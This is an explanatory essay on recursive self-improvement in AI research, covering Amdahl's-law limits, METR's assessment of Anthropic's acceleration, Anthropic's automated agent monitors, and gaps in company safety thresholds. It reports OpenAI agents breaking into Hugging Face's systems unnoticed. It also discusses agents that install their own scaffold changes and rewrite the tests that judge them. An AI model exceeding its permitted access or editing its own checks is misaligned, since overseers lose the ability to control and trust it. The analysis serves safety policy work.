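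His first reason is that AI is good at improving one number at a time, while building a leading model requires improving many things together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also recalls that when he was a doctoral student, people were excited about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of machine learning systems, but he says it never changed his job.

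Lambert's second reason is that adding more agents helps less and less. He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If agents can share out a fraction s of the work, and the rest has to happen in sequence, then n agents speed up the whole by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/n).

With s = 0.9, ten agents make the work about 5.3 times faster, and 10,000 agents make it only about 10 times faster. Lambert thinks few people could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Copies of similar models also tend to produce similar ideas, which is a particular problem for a system built on one frozen model.

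His third reason is that people will still decide which projects get computing power, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

One reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction is permanent or temporary. Amdahl's law doesn't settle this, because it holds the sequential part fixed. In the example, that part is work such as choosing the next experiment, and it limits the speed-up to a factor of 10. If AI learned to do this work ten times faster, the limit would rise to 100. Lambert's argument is strong for agents that wait for a person's instructions, but much weaker for AI that can do all of the research, including choosing experiments.

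People who expect a rapid takeoff usually have AI of the second kind in mind. They can still expect progress to accelerate as discoveries get harder, if AI researchers improve faster than the difficulty grows. They also doubt that companies would hold back computing power for long from AI researchers that saved more of it than they used.

Another reader suggested that companies could use large numbers of agents with little difficulty on tasks that are easy to check, and asked whether much of AI research could take this form. Lambert doubts that models can supply their own training data, at least for now, and wrote in the same discussion that they get the most out of existing data but are "quite awful" at creating new data.

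The two sides disagree partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Whitfill and Cunningham list Lambert among those who reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, so weaker feedback doesn't count by his definition. He accepts that models are already improving themselves, but predicts that friction will increase. Companies could test this prediction by measuring whether each new model raises research productivity by more or less than the previous one did.

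## When humans are no longer needed or no longer in control

Much of the friction that Lambert describes comes from people, who have to choose the experiments, check the results and decide which projects get computing power. Some definitions therefore count a process as recursive self-improvement only once AI no longer needs people. A separate worry is that people will lose control of the process. Either could happen without the other.

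### Four meanings of "no human oversight"

"No human oversight" can mean any of these:

- No human labour: AI proposes, builds and tests the changes.
- No human choice of goals: AI decides what to improve and what counts as better.
- No human approval: changes take effect without anyone accepting them first.
- No human ability to stop the process: nobody can halt it, even if they want to.

Suppose a company's agent rewrites its own scaffold every night. An engineer has told it to make fewer mistakes with customer refunds. She reads each change in the morning before installing it, and she can switch the agent off. The process no longer needs human labour, apart from her reading, but it still needs her approval. If she lets a test suite accept the changes instead, it no longer needs her approval either, but she still sets the goal and can switch the agent off.

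With an open-source agent, humans can be needed but not in control. Volunteers write the code, choose what to improve and approve every change. But once thousands of people have copies, nobody can stop the project, because anyone with a copy can continue it.

| Case | Do people do the work? | Do they choose the goals? | Do they approve each change? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer who reads each change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
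| Weco AI's search with 99 rewrites | No | Yes | No, a scoring rule does | Yes |
| RSI-Env in its freest setting | No | Only "improve yourself" | No | Yes |
| Open-source agent with many copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These conditions partly depend on each other. Approving a change takes work, so a process with no human labour has no human approval either. Being able to stop a process is also of little use if nobody knows it needs stopping. On 11–13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't know what they were doing. It worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It later paused some of its training, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives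 over 25% of its research and development*.

### The speed limit set by human work

The argument for treating human absence as the threshold applies Amdahl's law again, with people as the part that doesn't speed up. If people must do a tenth of the work at their own speed, a 100-day project still takes at least 10 days however good the AI gets, so the speedup is at most tenfold.

| Share of the work that people do | Speed-up if AI does the rest twice as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times as fast | Limit, however fast the AI |
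|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 2.0 | 100 | No limit from this cause |

Removing the last human contribution matters more when the AI is faster. If AI works twice as fast as people, automating the final tenth of the work makes the whole process only about 10% faster. If AI works 100 times as fast, it makes the process about eleven times faster. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI systems well beyond today's than for present ones.

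The calculation also assumes that the human share stays at one tenth. A company can shrink it by dropping checks it decides are unnecessary, or by hiring more people to do the checks in parallel. More reviewers wouldn't help if each decision depends on the one before, as when one experiment's result determines which experiment to run next.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to figures from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the researcher's output could only double, so they would need at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise suggests that the other work limits output less than this assumes, or that much of the extra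 code is worth less.

Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. On that assumption, all the economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He says others at METR disagree. His assumption is doubtful because METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

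### Acceleration with people, and autonomy without it

Even if research has a maximum speed, it can keep accelerating until it reaches that speed. It could go two, four and then eight times as fast as before while people still do a tenth of the work. At eight times the old speed, a decade's progress would take 15 months.

METR (2026) raised this objection in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. It said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated the research.

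Removing people also does not guarantee acceleration. Suppose a program that tunes an agent's prompt runs unattended overnight. It tries 500 wordings, tests each on the same 200 questions and installs the best one, raising the score from 71% to 78%. On the second night it gains another percentage point, and on the third it gains nothing. The program ran without human work or approval, but its search method never improved and it stopped finding better wordings. It would meet a threshold based only on human absence, yet it is one of the least worrying systems discussed here.

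Taking people out of the process is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. It matters more as a condition for the extreme version, in which research goes hundreds of times faster than people could manage. It also matters for safety at any speed, because a person who has to approve a change can refuse it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence about acceleration while people are still involved is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training, computing power, staff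 numbers, code output and the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and shows that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

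Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a separate objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord also gets an acceleration of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. If so, outsiders can't use the evidence METR found most persuasive to answer Ord's objection. The economist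 Karthik Tadepalli examined public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

Outsiders also can't check the newest models in the data. METR included three that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026 but not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

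### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then.

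As part of the case, Rodriguez points out that the speed-up started at about the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. The timing is suggestive, but the company may have made other changes in the same few months that caused the speed-up.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing independently, though METR saw some signs that independent contributions will soon matter more. One researcher described people discovering promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In that example, a person still supplies the ideas and AI makes them easier to try.

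In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and an individual's productivity can differ from the company's. A twelvefold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, would only double the overall speed.

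Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the missing material. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. The 80% figure should therefore count as the opinion of well-informed outsiders, not as a measurement. One point in its favour is that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

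Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, as of 12 November, the company was still saying that further reports would follow. By then Anthropic had told investors that it had met its own threshold for faster research, based on what it expected from future models.

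### Faster is not the same as accelerating

A company that doubles its speed and then stays at the new speed has not achieved self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year and then rises by 19. The table shows two ways this could continue.

| Points gained in | One rise in speed | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The year before the change | 10 | 10 |
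| Year 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Year 2 | 19 | 36 |
| Year 3 | 19 | 69 |

The two cases are identical after one year, and METR's data cover only about a year after the change. The first case could occur if AI became a useful research assistant in late 2025 and later models helped no more than the early ones. A steady 19 points a year could still be alarming, because a straight line on such an index already represents exponential growth in efficiency, according to the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use.

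If the speed-up kept climbing, as Rodriguez describes, two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Each step requires the speed to double again. METR found evidence of one doubling, but a feedback loop too weak to keep accelerating, as in the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, could also produce a single large rise.

There are reasons to take the second case seriously. METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently and automating more research tasks could raise them again. It found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

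It may also be overestimating the acceleration. AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI research might speed up first on those tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

The blogger thezvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation depends on the already faster pace continuing to accelerate, which can't yet be established from the data.

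Later measurements may not settle this quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an evaluation of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has its own measure of how much AI does, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

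- At AL3, AI "collaborates", which means that it does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of a task while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic plans to update the index regularly, but Rodriguez was still using the August figure in November.

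These figures fit METR's finding that assistance matters more than autonomy. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), well short of a doubling. AI must therefore also be speeding up work that it doesn't lead. The comparison is rough, because the index measures shares of the work as it is now, not as it was before AI.

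Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extrapolating from the February and August figures alone gives very different dates, since linear growth would reach 100% in early 2028 and exponential growth would reach it before the end of 2026. People would still supervise everything if the share reached 100% at AL4.

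Anthropic built the index itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that there is no standard method other laboratories could follow. If the models count too much work as led by Claude, the 26% figure is too high.

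Anthropic also published figures that are more informative about human approval than the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before it took place and blocked over 21,000 that month, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another program examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

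People at Anthropic choose the research goals and supervise the tasks, but they approve almost none of the individual steps. Fifty cases a week may be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the worst ones. The figures don't show whether the monitors do, because problems that both programs missed can't appear in them. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned investors that, as it uses Claude to go faster, it may lose sight of some of its own processes to a degree that could make them hard for any group of people to understand and control.

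### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that its "research intern" could already do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities.

OpenAI's claim concerns the length of task that AI can handle, while Anthropic's index measures the share of all research that AI leads. A company could have a research intern by OpenAI's definition and use it for 1% of its work, or have AI lead 26% of its work without any task lasting more than an hour. The two figures can't be used to rank the companies.

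OpenAI's claim also rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. These successes are weaker evidence of autonomy than successes without help, and they take up a person's time, which again limits the speed of improvement.

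### New models or new scaffolds

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the training of new models. AECI compares successive models, each with different weights, and METR looked mainly at how Anthropic trains them. The acceleration METR found is in producing new models, so it doesn't show how far a frozen model could get by rewriting its own scaffold.

Scaffolds probably contribute to the result, but these figures can't separate their effect from the model's. The Claude models that assist Anthropic's researchers work inside scaffolds, which the company can improve between one model and the next, so part of the productivity that employees credit to a new model may come from a better scaffold. Anthropic could test this by giving researchers the same model with scaffolds from October 2025 and October 2026 and comparing how much they get done with each.

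Scaffold experiments have gone further in removing people, at least for short periods. Agents did the rewriting in Weco AI's search and in the run that revised the harness around Kimi K3, but neither showed accelerating progress. Anthropic's research did speed up, but people were involved throughout.

People have more opportunity to intervene when a model is retrained than when an agent rewrites its own scaffold. Training a leading model requires a large computing budget, so someone has to decide to start it and can decide to stop. An agent can rewrite its scaffold with the computing power it already has, so nobody has to approve the change unless the agent's operator requires it.

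## What company safety thresholds would detect

A rule about reviewing scaffold changes would fit naturally in a company's safety framework, where the company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Companies write these rules themselves and usually decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research, but it is less clear that these thresholds would detect a frozen model improving through its scaffold.

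### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version (April 2025), has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough: an agent that is better than human research scientists, or a generational improvement in models, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. A company that doubled its 2024 speed would take about ten weeks, far too slow to reach Critical by this measure.

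OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026, so these levels may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still used the framework's cybersecurity threshold to assess the model Astra.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated research can be met in two ways:

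- Substitution: Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- Acceleration: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

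Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate would therefore bring a factor of 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the first level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google doesn't say how much faster counts as substantial. A model reaches the second level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

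| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | For how long | Must AI be able to replace people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help to researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or the speed of new model generations | Human scientists, or progress in 2024 | Several months, for speed | Yes, though the speed test doesn't check this |
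| Anthropic, substitution | Ability to do its researchers' work | Its whole research staff | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Rate of progress in AI capabilities | The expected rate and the fastest earlier rate | Not stated for the doubling | No |
| Google, acceleration | Rate of AI progress after using the model | Historical rates | Not stated | No |
| Google, automation | Ability to do a research team's work | Any Google team improving AI | Not stated | Yes |

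None of the thresholds requires people to have left the process. The substitution and automation levels depend on what AI could do, so a company could cross them while still employing all its researchers.

The consequences also differ. OpenAI won't deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough. Google recommends tighter protection of the model's weights at both levels. It also requires a review before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research, but it doesn't require one before developing the model further.

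Anthropic plans stronger security, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It commits to delaying development in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and when it has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. It may still pause in other circumstances.

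### A frozen model that doubles its performance

Suppose a company freezes a model on 1 January, and the agent built on it rewrites its own scaffold every day until the end of June. Its success rate on research tasks that take a skilled person a week rises from 30% to 60%. (If it had doubled its success rate at handling customer refunds instead, we wouldn't expect a threshold for AI research to apply.)

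OpenAI's High level could apply, because it concerns how much help researchers get. It refers to the model's impact, but researchers use the model through a scaffold, so a better scaffold can increase that impact. The agent's results don't establish the Critical level. Completing 60% of week-long tasks doesn't make an agent better than human research scientists, and the level's speed test counts new generations of models. Rewriting a scaffold doesn't produce a new generation, although the agent might help to train one.

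The doubling doesn't show that Anthropic's acceleration threshold was met either, because doubling performance is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. If earlier agents had gone from 15% to 30% in the previous six months, performance would have doubled in both periods. The policy also refers to AI capabilities overall, which could include gains from scaffolds, but Anthropic's capability index compares successive models. If the company scored each model only once, at release, the index would not include this agent's improvement.

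Google's acceleration level would apply only if the company had used the agent to develop AI and progress had sped up substantially as a result. Google's automation level and Anthropic's substitution route both require more than a 60% success rate on week-long tasks.

So the doubling might not cross any threshold, and that could be correct. But after the doubling, an assessment from January would be a poor guide to what the agent can do in June.

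### What would prompt a new assessment

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues claim that companies already test models with good scaffolds but schedule reassessments around training. A scaffold that changes between assessments would then go unexamined. The claim is about right for Google, only partly right for OpenAI, and not right for Anthropic.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it checks whether capabilities have changed materially, typically when it completes a post-training run (further training after the main run). It counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mostly from the same original training run. A model whose weights never change has no further post-training runs, so the usual check would not happen during the six months.

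Google has some protection against this. Its evaluators try to test the model with appropriate scaffolds, like those people are likely to build. It sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to leave a margin for progress between assessments. But that margin can be too small. If the alert is at 50 points on some test and the critical level is at 80, a model that scores 45 raises no alert. If a better scaffold then doubles its score to 90, it passes both levels before anyone has to test it again.

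The protection works only if the evaluators' scaffold is nearly as good as the one the agent will have in June, or if the margin is large enough to cover the difference. That is hard to guarantee, since even OpenAI nearly tripled its own model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings.

Google may also run its tests more often if progress is fast, and it can use information about its own research to judge whether a model has reached the research levels. It monitors models after release as well. Any of these could reveal the improvement, but none requires a new test by a set date or after a set amount of scaffold change.

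Google acknowledges in its framework that scaffolds matter here, and expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". But it uses this to argue against the most expensive security for the weights, since a thief who stole only the weights would gain less. It is also a reason to reassess the whole system when the workflow changes.

Anthropic assesses risk mainly on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that it judges pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The internal ones include, at a minimum, any model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model doesn't have to be retrained to be included, so a new report could cover the agent in the example again even though its weights hadn't changed.

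A scaffold change could still go unreported for almost seven months. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If one report covers 1 January and comes out on 31 January, the next might not appear until 31 July, so a change made on 2 January could go unreported until then. The policy requires evidence about each covered model's capabilities, but it doesn't require the tests to use the latest scaffold.

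Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than every model it has already analysed. If "model" means only the weights, the rule doesn't apply, because improving the surrounding software leaves the weights unchanged. If it means the model as Anthropic uses it, including that software, the rule could apply once someone at the company recognises the increased risk.

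An earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, dealt with this more directly. It required Anthropic to reassess after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Scaffold changes could count towards the second condition, so the claim by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues would not have fitted that version well either.

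OpenAI's framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. These include agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability, even if OpenAI uses them only internally, and significant changes to how it deploys an existing model. Of the three companies' rules, this one fits the example best, because a new scaffold can create a new agentic system without any training.

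However, the agent in the example improves a little every day. If its performance doubles in 180 days at a steady rate, it rises by about 0.4% per day, so no single rewrite looks like a substantial advance. To detect the doubling, someone has to compare the June agent with the January one.

A company could avoid this problem by measuring the total gain since its last full assessment. For example, it could run a standard set of tests every week and reassess whenever the score was 10% higher than at the last assessment. In this case, it would reassess about every four weeks, or six times in six months. The tests would miss any improvement in abilities they don't cover. Measuring the total gain would also partly follow Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' recommendation that auditors track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

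### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic has been unsure for some time how to tell whether a model has reached its research threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It also said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

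METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

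A small survey can miss a real effect. If 15% of a company's researchers would say that a model could do a junior colleague's job, a survey of ten researchers chosen at random has about a 20% chance of including none of them.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and other measures that would give earlier warning.

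METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but kept the objections about the survey and about acceleration before full automation. Its conclusion applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also changed the threshold during the year. Version 3.0, in February, referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in capabilities. A company could double its researchers' output without doubling its progress, for instance if experiments still took as long to run.

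Version 3.4 addressed a different case, in which AI doubles the speed of research but other problems halve it, so overall progress stays the same. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that this has been difficult to put into practice. The drawback of the change is that AI could already be doing much of the work of improving AI by the time the overall rate of progress starts to rise.

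The dispute became public in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

The public figures alone aren't enough to tell whether she is right. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year, so the requirement is 20. METR estimates that recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, which would be 19 points a year, with a confidence interval of 15 to 28. But METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the fastest earlier stretch. If the index had once risen by 12 points a year over three model generations, without much help from AI, the requirement would be 24.

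The other conditions are easier to meet, but may not all be met. The policy requires only that it be plausible that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR thinks it probably is. METR also sees a significant risk of even faster progress, but that may not meet the policy's requirement that greater acceleration seem likely.

Cotra's case is stronger if Anthropic's expectations count, which they do under the policy. According to thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic later estimated 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9. These estimates don't all cover the same models, so they don't show a clear trend, but a company that saw them could reasonably expect to reach 2.

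Anthropic's public response didn't directly answer her. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He said the analysis he promised would cover where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

Zinner reported that Anthropic was clearer with investors, telling them it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. This matches Cotra's conclusion, though not necessarily the reasoning behind it. The statement leaves open whether the progress Anthropic had already observed would have been enough.

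Crossing the threshold gives outsiders more access but doesn't automatically stop development. If Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report on a model past this threshold, it must let at least one outside reviewer see each part of the report, with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their assessment without disclosing confidential details. This access matters because Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report.

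### Proposals from outside the companies

A May 2026 article, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies have a financial interest in continuing development. It says that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 listed government institutes and specialist firms as outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks, but that self-improvement was the only tracked risk with no outside evaluators listed. The article also criticizes OpenAI for never defining the safeguards that would allow development to resume after a model reaches Critical.

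The article tentatively suggests a more concrete red line, based on writing a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It estimates that this takes a good researcher about two months without AI. A test like this would measure the scaffold's effect if evaluators ran it on the whole agent and repeated it when the scaffold changed. But one accepted paper wouldn't show that an agent can improve itself, or that it can keep producing good research.

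The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and Western countries, proposed a much broader rule in Beijing in March 2024. Under this rule, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule doesn't depend on retraining, a rate of progress or a level of ability, so it would apply to the agent in the example from its first successful rewrite.

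That breadth is useful because the rule covers small gains too, but it also makes the rule hard to apply. Read literally, it might require approval whenever an agent saves a useful note for later tasks. It is also unclear what counts as approval. An engineer could approve each rewrite, or approve six months of rewrites in advance and never look at them. Even reading every change might not be enough, because the statement requires human assistance as well as approval.

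A company could apply the rule only to changes that affect how the agent finds, tests or accepts further changes. The rule would then cover a new method for deciding which rewrites to keep, but not a note about one customer's database. It would miss some dangerous changes, such as a new tool for breaking into computers, which would need a separate rule.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on security risks, defines recursive self-improvement in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* as a process in which an AI system improves its architecture, training process or underlying code, becomes meaningfully more capable, and uses the improved version to make further improvements. It expects the gains to build up across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than arrive in a single breakthrough.

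This definition can include scaffold changes, but the six-month example doesn't automatically meet it. The agent rewrote its own code and became more capable. We would also need to know whether the added capability helped it find the later improvements, or whether it would have found them with its January scaffold anyway. Comparing the January and improved versions from a common starting point would help answer this.

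The Institute says there is no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. It plans to work with developers, evaluators and governments to identify thresholds and decide who should respond when a system reaches one. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Safeguards based on configuration could differ between two agents with the same weights. An agent that can only suggest changes to its scaffold might need weaker safeguards than one that can install those changes and rewrite the tests used to evaluate them.
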